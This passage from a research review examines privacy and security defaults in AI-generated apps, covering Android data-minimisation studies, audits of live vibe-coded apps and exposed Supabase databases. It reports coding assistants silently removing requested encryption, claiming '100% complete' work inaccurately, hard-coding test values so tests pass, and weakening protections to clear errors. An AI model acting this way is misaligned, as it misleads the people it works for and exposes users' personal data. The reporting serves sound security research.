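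The paper reports that 76% of the apps showed at least one sign related to data minimisation. For some scenarios, the detectors looked for any relevant code, good or bad, so this figure isn't the share of apps that mishandle data. It seems to include apps that were flagged only because they delete old data.

### Thirty requests to four systems

To test generated code, Liao and Xing wrote 30 prompts, three for each scenario. The prompts described what an app should do but did not specify how it should handle data. One asked for an app that shows the weather near the user's current location. Cursor, running with Codex, and three models from 2025 each built a complete app from every prompt. The researchers ran the detectors on the apps and examined the findings by hand.

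The table gives the number of risky instances for each system. The column for popular apps shows the share that the detectors flagged in the large scan, where the scan produced a comparable figure.

| Stage | Risky practice | Popular apps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cursor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Lists permissions it never uses | 19.8% | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
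| Permission | Asks before a feature needs the permission | 7.5% | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Acquisition | Reads every field when it needs a few | 2.2% | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Transmission | Sends personal data the feature doesn't need | 8.6% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Storage | Writes personal data to logs | 7.1% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Storage | Lets Android back up everything | 46.3% | 20 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 104 |
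| Storage | Keeps encryption keys in ordinary storage | no figure | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Storage | Handles fingerprints or face data itself | none found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage | Stores account data unencrypted | no figure | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Retention | Keeps data with no expiry or clean-up | no figure | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Total | | | 46 | 57 | 59 | 57 | 219 |

Unrestricted backup accounts for 104 of the 219 risky instances, or 47%. Excluding it leaves 26 to 31 instances per system, or about one per app, and reduces Gemini's advantage over GPT-5.2 from 11 instances to three.

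The retention row varies most in relative terms, from one instance for Gemini to eight for GPT-5.2. With only 30 apps per system, chance could explain much of this variation. It is also unclear how many apps stored anything that should expire.

### The backup setting

Android can copy an app's data to the user's Google account and restore it on a new phone. The feature is on unless the developer turns it off. Suppose the medication app keeps its entries in a database called `medicines.db` and stores a login token in a separate file. The unrestricted version needs one line in the manifest:

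```xml
<application android:allowBackup="true">
```

Leaving out the `allowBackup` attribute has the same effect. In both cases Android copies all the data it is able to, including the login token. To restrict the backup, the developer points to a file of rules:

```xml
<application
    android:allowBackup="true"
    android:fullBackupContent="@xml/backup_rules">
```

The rules file then names what Android should copy:

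```xml
<full-backup-content>
    <include domain="database" path="medicines.db" />
</full-backup-content>
```

Once the backup rules include something by name, Android leaves everything else out of the cloud backup, so the token stays on the phone. Newer versions of Android also read a separate rules file for transfers between phones. Day-to-day users can't tell the two versions of the app apart.

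Leaving the login token out of the backup barely inconveniences the patient, who can log in again. Whether to back up the list of medicines, however, depends on what the patient values. Someone who loses a phone will want two years of dosing history back, but someone who shares a Google account with a partner may not want the list stored there. Liao and Xing count an app as risky if it has no backup rules. An app that turned backup off would pass, even though users who lost their phones would also lose their history.

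Of the 4,577 popular apps that left backup unrestricted, 4,345 had kept Google's default setting for Android, and 232 had explicitly turned backup on without adding rules.

Liao and Xing found no mishandled biometric data in the popular apps or the generated ones, and they suggest that models have learned some security-sensitive practices better than others. A simpler explanation is that Android's standard login prompt leaves very little to get wrong, because it gives the app only the match result and never the fingerprint itself.

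### Do models amplify human habits?

Liao and Xing conclude that models learn risky habits from existing code and "amplify" them. The backup figures seem to support this. Each app has one backup configuration, so the 104 cases among 120 generated apps mean 87% left backup unrestricted, compared with 46% of the popular apps.

The generated apps were first drafts, though, while an app with 10 million downloads has usually gone through years of releases, often at a company with lawyers and a security team. A fairer comparison would use human programmers' first drafts from the same 30 prompts, but Liao and Xing didn't make one. Their prompts also deliberately targeted the ten scenarios, so the generated apps had more occasions than most apps to read contacts or ask for a location.

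The results in the other rows of the table are mixed. At most 10% of the generated apps listed a permission they never used, about half the share among popular apps. Unnecessary transmission was also rarer, at 5% or less compared with 8.6%. But up to 16% of the generated apps asked for a permission too early, about twice the share in the scan. These figures are upper limits because one app can contain several instances. The age of the apps could explain the difference in unused permissions. Programmers remove features from an old app and forget to remove the matching line in the manifest, but a new app hasn't had time for that to happen.

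The backup result may come from Android's default, which applies whenever the model leaves backup settings out of the manifest, regardless of its training data. If the model writes `allowBackup="true"` without backup rules, it has probably repeated a familiar pattern from other people's code. Liao and Xing's counts don't separate these cases, but checking the generated manifests would.

### Thirty-one guidelines and a count of zero

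Liao and Xing derived 31 guidelines for programmers from the scan, such as requesting only the database columns a feature needs, keeping raw user input out of logs, and clearing login data when a user logs out. When they added the guidelines to the same 30 prompts, the number of risky instances fell to zero for all four systems.

This is good evidence that the models can write the more careful version, since a model that didn't know how to restrict a backup would still have failed after being told to do it. The guidelines here told the model almost exactly what to write. Generic security advice helped far less in Yu and colleagues' medical records task, where the missing permission rule was specific to the project.

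The main weakness of the test is that the guidelines and the scoring cover the same ten scenarios. For example, one guideline is to define backup rules, and in the scan the detector flagged apps that had backup enabled and no rules. A model that follows the guideline may well pass even if its rules file includes the login token in the backup. The zero result also doesn't cover problems outside the ten scenarios, such as an administrator page that shows everyone's entries.

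A harder test would leave out one guideline, such as the one on backups. A model that still restricted backups after reading the other 30 would have applied something of the general principle, while one that went back to unrestricted backups would have followed only the listed instructions. Liao and Xing could also have tried a single sentence, such as "collect and keep as little personal data as possible", to see how much of the improvement depends on the full list.

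They also don't report whether the apps still worked, and an app that stores nothing and sends nothing would have a perfect score.

### Four builds by Privacy International

Liao and Xing scored what a model produced from a single prompt. The builds in Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* are closer to ordinary vibe coding, because people kept working with the assistant after the first version. Privacy International, a charity that campaigns on surveillance and data protection, asked an experienced programmer to build a web app for recording medicines and health measurements, as well as a server and a messaging app for Matrix, an open standard that lets different chat services exchange messages. A novice built a website for reviews of hiking trails.

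The health app closely resembles the medication app in the earlier example. People could record medicines, doses, blood pressure and anxiety scores, and share summaries with a carer. Registration and login worked, and the app offered administrators an extra login step. But the assistant's code stored passwords without a salt.

That mistake seems unusual. Ong and Vikati's agents routinely salted passwords, and *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a comparison of code from several models, reports no use of weak hash functions such as MD5. The bcrypt library adds a salt automatically, so the health app probably used a general-purpose hash function instead.

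The health app also gave administrators access to "aggregated user data" by default. Privacy International regards this as a failure to protect patients from the people who run the app. How serious it is depends on what "aggregated" means. Average blood pressure across all users reveals little about any one patient, but a page that collects everyone's entries in one place reveals a lot. Either way, the assistant made a choice that operators and patients could reasonably disagree about.

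The assistant built the first version of the messaging app to send every message unencrypted, a setting that Matrix permits. The programmer then asked for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipients read a message. The assistant invented its own method instead of using the standard one, and no other Matrix app could read the messages. When the programmer asked for the Matrix standard by name, the assistant chose Olm, a library that Matrix had deprecated in 2024.

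As the programmer pointed out more problems, the assistant began removing the app's encryption entirely, without announcing or explaining the change. The app kept sending messages as before. The assistant later started work on Olm's replacement but never finished it.

The unencrypted first version was a silent default. Removing the encryption later was worse, because by then the programmer had explicitly chosen encryption and had good reason to think the messages were protected. The programmer could not have relied on the assistant's replies to discover the change, since Privacy International says that it also described its own work inaccurately. On the Matrix server, the assistant announced a "100% complete implementation" while the program kept much of its data only in memory and would lose it at the next restart. When the programmer asked for tests, the assistant hard-coded values so that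 the tests would pass.

Four builds can show that an assistant can do these things, but not how often. Nobody repeated a build to see whether the salt would be missing again. Privacy International mentions Cursor, Claude Code, Lovable and Codex as examples of vibe coding tools but doesn't specify which tool or model produced any of the four programs, or when. The remark about Olm suggests that the messaging tests took place after Olm was deprecated in 2024. Without the model's name, no one can check whether its successor behaves the same way.

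### Sign-up forms, consent and tracking

Defaults can also appear in an app's interface. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 write 1,080 components of online shops, such as shopping carts, sign-up forms and membership cancellation pages. Designers then checked each component for deceptive design, meaning features that steer users towards what benefits the business at users' expense. They found at least one such feature in 55.8% of the components.

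More than 66% of the membership sign-up components and 51% of the account creation components collected details such as an email address without a privacy notice. Some sign-up windows had no close button, so visitors had to register or leave the page. A few cancellation pages let members pause their membership but not end it.

The overall figure depends on a broad definition of deception. About a fifth of the instances were colours that the designers judged manipulative, such as a bright red purchase button. The prompts also asked for components that closely resemble a real shop, which makes the tricks that real shops use more likely. A privacy notice missing from a single component is weaker evidence than one missing from a whole website, because the website might show the notice at the bottom of every page.

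Instructions helped much less here than in Liao and Xing's test. In a follow-up with six kinds of component and two models, 54.2% of the components were deceptive when the prompt expressed no preference. The rate was 48.6% when the prompt said to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs, and 38.9% when it listed twelve human values, including privacy and informed consent. The differences between the prompts weren't statistically significant. One likely reason instructions helped less is that "avoid manipulation" doesn't specify what counts as manipulation, whereas "define backup rules" names a specific task.

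It was easier to push the models towards deceptive design. In the main study, a prompt that asked them to maximise sales and similar business measures raised the share of deceptive components from 52.5% to 68.3%. An operator who asks for a shop that sells more may therefore get a pushier sign-up form than they intended, and may not be told. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Krauß and colleagues in which 20 people used ChatGPT to make shop pages. Every page contained at least one deceptive feature, and ChatGPT never warned about them.

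Chen and colleagues also asked each model to explain its design, and the designers used these explanations to judge features they couldn't see, such as when a sign-up window would appear. Part of the count therefore depends on the models describing their own work correctly. *Design Theater* (2026), a study of 120 interfaces from five design tools, found widespread mismatches between the reasoning a tool showed its user and the interface it built, mostly in how the interface functioned. A user who relies on that reasoning could misunderstand what the app does.

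Evidence on consent comes mainly from written plans. Kesari, Breaux and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Text to Tech Specs*, used GPT-4o to write step-by-step descriptions of how people would use mobile apps, and selected 30 of them. They had the model check each description against two Californian rules about selling or sharing personal data. One rule requires people who have opted out to confirm twice before a company may resume selling or sharing their data. The other requires consent before a company sells or shares the data of anyone under 16.

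The study's preliminary conclusion is that the model could automate parts of the work but often reasoned poorly about finer legal points. One of the generated descriptions covers an audiobook app from opening it to adding a book to the library, but has no step about what happens to the listening history. An assistant that builds an app from such a description has to decide that itself. The study ends with the amended descriptions, so it can't show whether a generated app would ask for consent correctly.

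Tracking by outside companies has received even less attention, and there seems to be no published test of how often assistants add outside analytics, with or without a request for usage figures. In the popular apps, Liao and Xing found that much of the transmission came from ready-made components for advertising and analytics. One advertising component, Chartboost, read the record of a user's consent choices from the app's storage and forwarded it to its own tracking system. The generated apps had only six transmission problems in total, but there is little reason to install an advertising component when the request is for a weather app. A request such as "show me how many people use my app" would require a choice between counting visits within the app and sending them to another company.

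### What generated code writes to logs

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of logging by agents, measures how much they log. It compared 4,550 code changes by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 established open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects, people changed logging more often than agents did. Their log messages were usually about the same length and had similar severity levels.

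None of these measures covers what the log messages contain, so an agent could match the human programmers on all of them and still log the name of every medicine.

In the study, agents often did not follow instructions about logging. Of the 1,308 agent changes for which the researchers could see a task description or an instruction file, only 61 came with any instruction about logging. Ouatiti and colleagues report that agents failed to comply 67% of the time. That matches the failure rate for changes with an instruction in the task description, where five of 15 complied. Where a project's instruction file asked for logs, three of 36 changes added them.

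These numbers probably overstate how often agents disobeyed, because some agents may never have received the file and some small changes may have had nothing worth logging. Even so, they are far from the perfect compliance in Liao and Xing's test, where the guidelines were part of the prompt and the app was new.

People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the agents' logging, mostly without commenting on the logging in a review. Ouatiti and colleagues call these people "silent janitors", a role that usually nobody fills for a vibe-coded app.

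Evidence about the contents of logs is scattered. Liao and Xing found 15 cases of careless logging in the generated apps. In the popular apps, the same detector found 3,010 places where sensitive data reached a log, including text users had typed, precise locations, and server responses that can contain login tokens. *Security of LLM-generated Code* counts 381 cases in which generated code could expose sensitive information, 29% of which involved unfiltered error messages. These messages mostly reveal the app's structure and database commands, which help an attacker but aren't personal data.

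*Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (Marri, 2026) describes building a banking app with Claude over two weeks. In one example, the assistant's code wrote the user's password into the audit log, the record of who did what in the system. Hashing a password in the database gives little protection if the log contains the original. This is a single example from one developer's project, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

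A log's contents also depend on its level, the setting that determines how much detail a program records. *Towards Secure Logging* (2026), which classifies security problems in logging code, gives an example from Apache Zeppelin, a data analysis tool. Zeppelin printed a user's encrypted key to the log, but only at the "debug" level, which programmers use to find faults. Such a line does no harm until someone turns on debug logging in the live app. An operator may therefore depend on two defaults, the text of the log message and the program's log level.

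A direct test would be fairly easy. A researcher could ask several agents to build the medication app, enter a made-up medicine name in each version, cause a few errors and search the logs for the name.

### How long generated apps keep data

There is less evidence on retention than on logging. Liao and Xing's 17 instances are the only count among these studies, and they concern data on the user's phone. A web app keeps most of its data on a server, where the operator has to decide how long to keep entries, what happens when someone closes an account, and how long deleted entries stay in backups. None of the tests of generated apps described here measures any of these. Privacy International's health app would have been a good place to test this, but the charity doesn't report what happened to a patient's records when the patient left.

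Models have few good examples to learn from in existing code. Liao and Xing's detectors found an explicit clean-up mechanism in only 566 of the 9,875 popular apps. The most common kind cleared temporary files that the app could recreate. The rarest kind, clearing login data when a user logs out or changes their credentials, appeared only twice in the records they examined. They consider automatic expiry the strongest practice. For instance, the messaging app Telegram deletes stored fact-checks once they expire.

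*From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) tested how five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, write data protection impact assessments, which are reports on the risks of a planned use of personal data. Some models included limits on how long to store the data, and others left them out. More detailed prompts generally produced more complete documents. These results are for documents rather than apps, but a model that omits storage limits from a privacy assessment seems unlikely to add a deletion routine to an app unless someone mentions one.

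People who write rules for assistants can also overlook data retention. Marri's banking project began with 15 mandatory security principles for the generated code. Under these principles, the code must encrypt sensitive stored data, keep passwords out of logs and make access tokens expire within 15 minutes, but there is no limit on how long the bank keeps a customer's data.

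## Audits of live applications and reported exposures

In the tests described so far, researchers wrote the requests. Published apps show whether the same gaps reach the public, though an outsider has to work out who left each gap and whether anyone intended it. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 live apps whose code is public on GitHub.

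### Finding apps that an agent wrote

Deng and colleagues looked for vibe-coded projects on GitHub by searching for traces that AI coding tools leave, since the projects aren't labeled as vibe-coded. For example, Claude Code leaves a folder named `.claude`, and Lovable, a website that builds apps from descriptions, writes its name into the page's author field. The search found 74,800 projects, and filters for size, documentation and purpose reduced these to 38,078. The researchers then kept only the 9,041 projects in which an AI tool had written the first saved version, at least 90% of all saved changes and at least 90% of the lines.

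The median project had 8,254 lines of code and took about eight days from first change to last. About 96% of projects were web apps, and 984 of those had a working public address. The 200 audited apps were a random sample of the 984.

The 90% rule excludes any app that a programmer substantially repaired by hand, so the results apply to vibe coding in the narrow sense. The sample may still include careful operators who read the code and ask the agent to fix flaws, because the rule can't be used to tell them apart from people who never read the code.

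Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every app with two different sets of security instructions. They produced 11,150 reports, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 candidate vulnerabilities by merging duplicates. Another agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach the weak point and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers then checked the code and the site themselves and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, counting only those that both judged exploitable.

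Two security researchers from outside the project audited 20 of the apps without seeing the method's results and found no flaws it had missed. With only 20 apps checked, the method could still be missing flaws in up to about 15% of apps (3/20, a standard approximation). It found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app.

### What the audit found

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median number of vulnerabilities in those 182 was six. Some of them may have had only one minor flaw, so the severity ratings are more informative. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities High or Critical.

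Access-control flaws were the most common, with 339 vulnerabilities across 64% of the apps. Injection flaws affected 54% of the apps, and authentication failures affected 51.5%. About three quarters of the access-control flaws were in server code, which the operator of a working app has no reason to inspect. These results fit Yu and colleagues' finding that models did especially badly when a task depended on an unstated permission rule.

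The 15 small apps, with up to 5,000 lines of code, averaged about two vulnerabilities each and had more per line than the large apps.

### Eight ways a vulnerability got in

Two of the researchers read the code for each vulnerability, the change that introduced it and any nearby comments, then labelled how it arose. They settled on eight failure modes. The last column gives the share rated High or Critical. The figure for invented functions was calculated from the totals.

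| Failure mode | What happened | Number | Share of all | High or Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code breaks a rule the request did not state | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | The app uses a stand-in suitable only for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some parts of the app and misses others | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
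| Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | A task marked "to do" stays undone | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
| Insecure instructions | The project's own instructions ask for something unsafe | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

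Simplified versions of the researchers' examples show how ordinary these mistakes look. In a case of incomplete change propagation, the agent added a key check for new addresses in the app and left 11 older ones open:

```js
app.use('/api/v1', requireKey, newRoutes)   // new: needs a key
app.post('/transcribe', handler)            // old: open to anyone
```

A forgotten obligation let anyone log in with just an email address, because the database had no password field yet when the agent wrote the login page:

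```js
const user = await findUser(email)
// TODO: check the password
login(user)
```

One function-fix side effect began with an error in the login service. The agent got around it by adding a second way in, with a fixed name and password in the code:

```js
if (name === 'test' && password === 'test123') login(admin)
```

For hallucination, the example is an encryption function that the agent made up. The call fails, the error handling hides the failure, and the app goes on storing secrets without effective encryption:

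```js
try { secret = crypto.createCipherGCM(key).update(secret) }
catch { /* carry on */ }
save(secret)
```

The insecure instruction came from a project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. It told the agent to disguise a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character along the alphabet, and then publish it with the code. The agent did as it was told:

```js
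const key = shiftBack('tl-bcd123')   // really sk-abc012
```

### Unstated rules, demo settings and steps left to the user

The three modes closest to silent defaults account for 904 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities. In the medication app, a hidden security rule might concern how a page displays a medicine's name:

```js
document.write(entry.medicine)   // also runs any script in the name
```

If a patient types a script instead of "aspirin", it runs in the browser of the next person who opens the list. The app should first convert the special characters so that the browser treats them as text. Deng and colleagues' other examples are hashing credentials and checking permissions on the server. Hardly any informed operator would choose to skip these protections, so the largest group in the audit consists mostly of defects and settings with one good answer.

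The 55.5% figure is uncertain because the researchers examined the finished projects, not the conversations that produced them. They acknowledge that they could recognise an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments. Some of the 658 cases may therefore result from an operator's instruction, such as "skip the login for now", in an unsaved chat. The study's replay experiment, which reran 70 of the cases with known prompts, avoids this problem.

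Demo-oriented design is more interesting as a default, because the setting may be sensible on the first evening. One app was supposed to encrypt login tokens before storing them in the browser:

```js
function encrypt(text) { return btoa(text) }   // Base64, for demo
```

Base64 encodes data in a small set of characters, and anyone can reverse it without a key. That hardly matters while the developer is the only user, but when the app goes public, the function stays the same and the screens look the same. The "for demo" comment probably affected the classification, since without it the same line could easily have counted as a hidden security rule.

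User-dependent security covers chores that an experienced developer does from habit, such as updating old components, changing initial passwords and keeping secret files out of Git, the system that records a project's versions. In one project, the agent exported the database for backup:

```js
writeFile('backups/patients.json', JSON.stringify(patients))
```

The code relied on somebody telling Git to ignore the folder. The user didn't, and published names, email addresses and password hashes on GitHub. This kind of leak can happen only in a public project, and every project in the sample was public, so the 6.1% figure may not apply to private code. Like most tests of generated code, the audit also can't show whether the agent mentioned this step, only that the user published the app without taking it.

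### The missing human comparison

Deng and colleagues had no matched group of apps written by people. For reference, they cite OWASP's 2025 survey of web security, in which 3.74% of apps had broken access control, compared with 64% of the apps they studied, but they warn against comparing the two figures directly. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap, since few apps get four audits and a round of live probes.

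People made similar mistakes before vibe coding. *18th March 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes a scan of apps built on Firebase, a Google service that lets an app's pages read and write a database directly. The researchers found over 124 million unprotected records across 900 apps, including 20 million passwords, many of them in plain text. Only 24% of the site owners they contacted fixed the problem.

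As with Liao and Xing's generated apps, a fair comparison would need human-written apps at a similar stage. A programmer's eight-day project might not do well in such an audit either.

### Row-level security and the Lovable flaw

The Firebase cases are relevant because many vibe-coded apps share the same design. Apps built with Lovable often have no back end of their own to control who can see which data. The browser contacts Supabase, the database host, directly and identifies the app with a key that any visitor can copy from the page.

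The key is harmless if the database itself decides which rows each visitor may see. This is called row-level security. Pluto's *CVE-2025–48757* gives the usual pattern, which would look like this for the medication app:

```sql
ALTER TABLE entries ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_entries ON entries FOR SELECT
  USING (patient_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line blocks access to the table, and the policy then allows access to rows in which the patient's number matches the logged-in user's. If someone requests the whole table, the database returns only that person's entries. A visitor who isn't logged in gets none. Without the first line, the policy has no effect and anyone with the public key can fetch everything. A policy that ends in `USING (true)` is just as bad for privacy, because the condition holds for every row.

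In March 2025, Matt Palmer noticed that he could read the email addresses of about 500 people from a site built with Lovable. He and a colleague wrote a script that opened the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase, recorded each database request, and repeated it asking for all the data. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that this worked at 303 endpoints in 170 projects (10.3% of those scanned). The script opened only home pages, so it will have missed tables that appear only after login. It may also have counted some tables that were meant to be public, since Palmer describes no step to exclude them.

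Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had a policy, so a policy of `USING (true)` would have passed. In May he went back to the first site and found that its protection applied only to requests that carried a login. When he removed the login from a request, he could again read the data and could add a record that marked his own account as paid.

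Palmer then published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. But NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), from the American government's vulnerability database, marks the flaw as disputed and records Lovable's argument that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

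That may be true contractually, but it is a weak description of what customers know, because a person who has never heard of row-level security can't notice that it is missing. Palmer had an interest in the matter too, since he worked for Replit, a rival of Lovable. Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* describes a public quarrel between the companies and quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that a tool which makes publishing easy "should also make it hard to accidentally expose sensitive data."

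Two larger scans in autumn 2026 suggest that the problem persists. Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026) reports that the security company UpGuard scanned websites that use Supabase. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells such checks, describes the method. Cornelißen's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt to scan Lovable projects from a public web archive.

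| Scan | Sites checked | Readable without login | With personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 showcased Lovable projects | 170 (10.3%) | no count |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | about 300,000 sites using Supabase | 16,326 (about 5%) | 9,104 |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 24,664 (71%) | 7,403 with email addresses |

The 5% and the 71% measure different things. UpGuard asked each database for a table named "users", which an operator would rarely want to publish. Crissy Field counted every site that sent any database records on the first visit, which includes shops displaying their products. The 7,403 sites with email addresses are a better indication of trouble. Some of the addresses may be business contacts, but others clearly weren't, such as those of a forum with over 80,000 readable profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages.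 UpGuard blames apps built by coding agents, but its sample covers Supabase customers in general, including people who wrote their own code.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. Its founder said publicly that he hadn't written any of its code. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz opened the site, found its Supabase key in the page within minutes and tried it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database had no row-level security to limit what the key could access.

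The key gave access to about 4.75 million records. These included 1.5 million tokens that anyone could have used to take over agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses, and private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other companies' services. The researchers could also edit other users' posts.

Wiz attributes the exposure to a single configuration setting, but the repair took four rounds and just over three hours in all. The first fix came less than two hours after Wiz made contact and covered three tables. The second covered four more. The researchers then found that they could still change public posts, and after that was fixed they found more exposed tables. Row-level security applies to each table separately, so an agent that adds a table later can create the same gap again.

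The founder's remark shows that AI wrote the code, but not what he asked for or whether the assistant warned him, and Wiz doesn't report either detail.

### RedAccess's 380,000, 5,000 and 2,000

In May 2026 several news outlets reported on a scan by RedAccess, an Israeli security start-up, but described its numbers differently. The scan covered Lovable, Replit, Base44 (another app builder, owned by the website company Wix) and the web hosting service Netlify.

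Published accounts of RedAccess's findings on exposed vibe-coded apps differ. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports 380,000 publicly accessible "assets", including about 5,000 with sensitive corporate data. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) repeats this. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* follows WIRED, which reported more than 5,000 apps with practically no login or other protection, of which close to 2,000 seemed to expose private data. SOFX's *RedAccess Finds 5,000 Vibe-Coded Apps Leaking Corporate and Medical Data* (2026) combines the two accounts. Its headline says all 5,000 apps leak data, but its text gives close to 2,000 as the number with private data. At the end of the month, The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which promotes RedAccess's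 full report, gave a third description.

| Account | About 5,000 | About 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | contained sensitive corporate data | not mentioned |
| PPC Land, after WIRED | had practically no protection | seemed to expose private data |
| The Hacker News | looked corporate | held sensitive data |

The last version probably describes RedAccess's method best. The company started with 380,000 public addresses, identified roughly 5,000 that seemed to belong to businesses, and found sensitive material in a little over 2,000 of those. If so, Axios's figure for sensitive data is more than double the correct number.

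None of the three numbers measures the share of vibe-coded apps that leak private data. All 380,000 addresses were public, and many were probably ordinary websites. The 2,000 are about 0.5% of them, but that isn't a leak rate, because an app that didn't look corporate could still expose what medicines someone takes.

Axios checked several of the apps itself, including ones that contained details of clinical trials in the UK, a Brazilian bank's financial information and a cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. RedAccess also reported conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. Its list of exposed apps also includes a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium, which they may have wanted to be accessible without a password so they could open it from any phone.

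The platforms objected to the findings and to how RedAccess had handled them. Masad said that RedAccess gave Replit 24 hours and no list of affected users, and that public apps are expected to be reachable on the internet. Wix said that RedAccess had withheld the app addresses it needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. Lovable also complained of missing addresses but said it was investigating. Netlify didn't reply to Axios. The addresses matter partly because an outsider can't always tell real records from made-up test data.

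Masad's reply is in tension with what he had said about Lovable a year earlier. The two positions are compatible only if users see the public-or-private switch, which is much easier to understand than a database policy. The researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting.

Most of these scans come from companies that sell protection against the problems they found. The individual exposures are still well supported, since journalists confirmed some of them and Moltbook's team repaired its database. The commercial interest matters more for the totals, because each company decides what counts as exposed and which number to announce first.

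### The platform's setting, the model's code and the user's choice

Strangers may be able to read an app's data because of the hosting platform's default, the code the model wrote, or a setting the user deliberately chose. Most of the counts above combine these causes. A November 2026 test by the security company Claroc comes closest to separating them.

Grok Build, a feature of the AI assistant Grok, builds an app from a chat and publishes it. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that users choose who may open the app when they publish it, and that "Anyone with the link" was already selected. The other options are "Invited users" and "Only you". In ChatGPT's app builder, the setting was "Only me" until researchers changed it.

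Claroc found 37,571 Grok-built apps, and 35,578 of them (95%) opened without a login. Most were games, landing pages and calculators. About one in ten held internal business or personal data, and Claroc rated the material in roughly 2% as high or critical. One contractor's timesheet app had every employee's password in its code.

It is unclear how much of the 95% is due to the preselected option. People who make a game usually want others to play it, and there is no comparable count for ChatGPT's apps. Claroc also found the apps through records of their addresses, which are created when someone opens an app, so widely shared apps may have been easier to find. These records also make "Anyone with the link" less private than it seems. Grok suggests four random words as an app's name, which a stranger couldn't guess but could find in the records.

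To see what the model did, Claroc had Grok build two apps with invented data and left the preselected option in place. The first was a contact list. Grok gave it a database and no login, and a visitor in a private browser window could add entries that others then saw. The second was a customer list for a sales team of four. Grok added login buttons on its own initiative, an example of unprompted hardening, but put two steps in the wrong order. In simplified form:

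```js
team.add(visitor)
if (team.includes(visitor)) showCustomers()
```

The application made every user a team member at login, before it checked membership, so everyone passed the check. An outsider's account could read every customer record, and the researchers used it to edit one record and delete another. The operator would have seen a working login page and had less reason to worry than if there had been no login.

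The exposure required both the open link and the faulty check. If the platform had defaulted to "Only you", the faulty check would have been harmless until the owner shared the app. If the check had been correct, a stranger who opened the link would have reached only the login page. The owner can see the preselected option and its two alternatives, but someone who doesn't read code can't tell that two lines are in the wrong order.

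Responsibility for Lovable's missing policies is harder to assign. Supabase decided that an app's public key could reach a table without row-level security, Lovable decided to build on Supabase, and the model left out the policy or wrote a poor one. Palmer's advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), blames insufficient default policies in Lovable's generated projects. According to the record of the dispute, Lovable holds the customer responsible, although the customer is the one party that probably made no decision about the policies.

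### Later changes to the defaults

Platforms can loosen or tighten a default after publication. In April 2026, people found that they could read the chats in which others had built public Lovable projects. Borecraft (2026), a small security site, reports that Lovable first called this intentional, then reversed the change that had made the chats readable. An operator who had pasted a password into such a chat would have exposed it without changing any setting. After Claroc's report, SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, took down 24 apps built by its own staff and by staff at the social network X, but left other users' apps online.

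Supabase stopped opening new tables to its data interface by default on 30 October 2026, according to Abbi Labs. Browsers reach tables through this interface. Existing tables keep their current access, so an unprotected table in a medication app published in September would still be open.

In new apps, the change makes a missing access setting noticeable, because the list of medicines stays empty until someone grants access to the table. An operator will notice the empty list and ask the agent to fix it. The agent can make the list appear either with a rule that gives each patient access to only their own rows or by opening the table to everyone. The 100 function-fix cases in the 200-app audit began similarly, with an error that the agent cleared by loosening a protection.

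## Experiments that vary the prompt, the model and the harness

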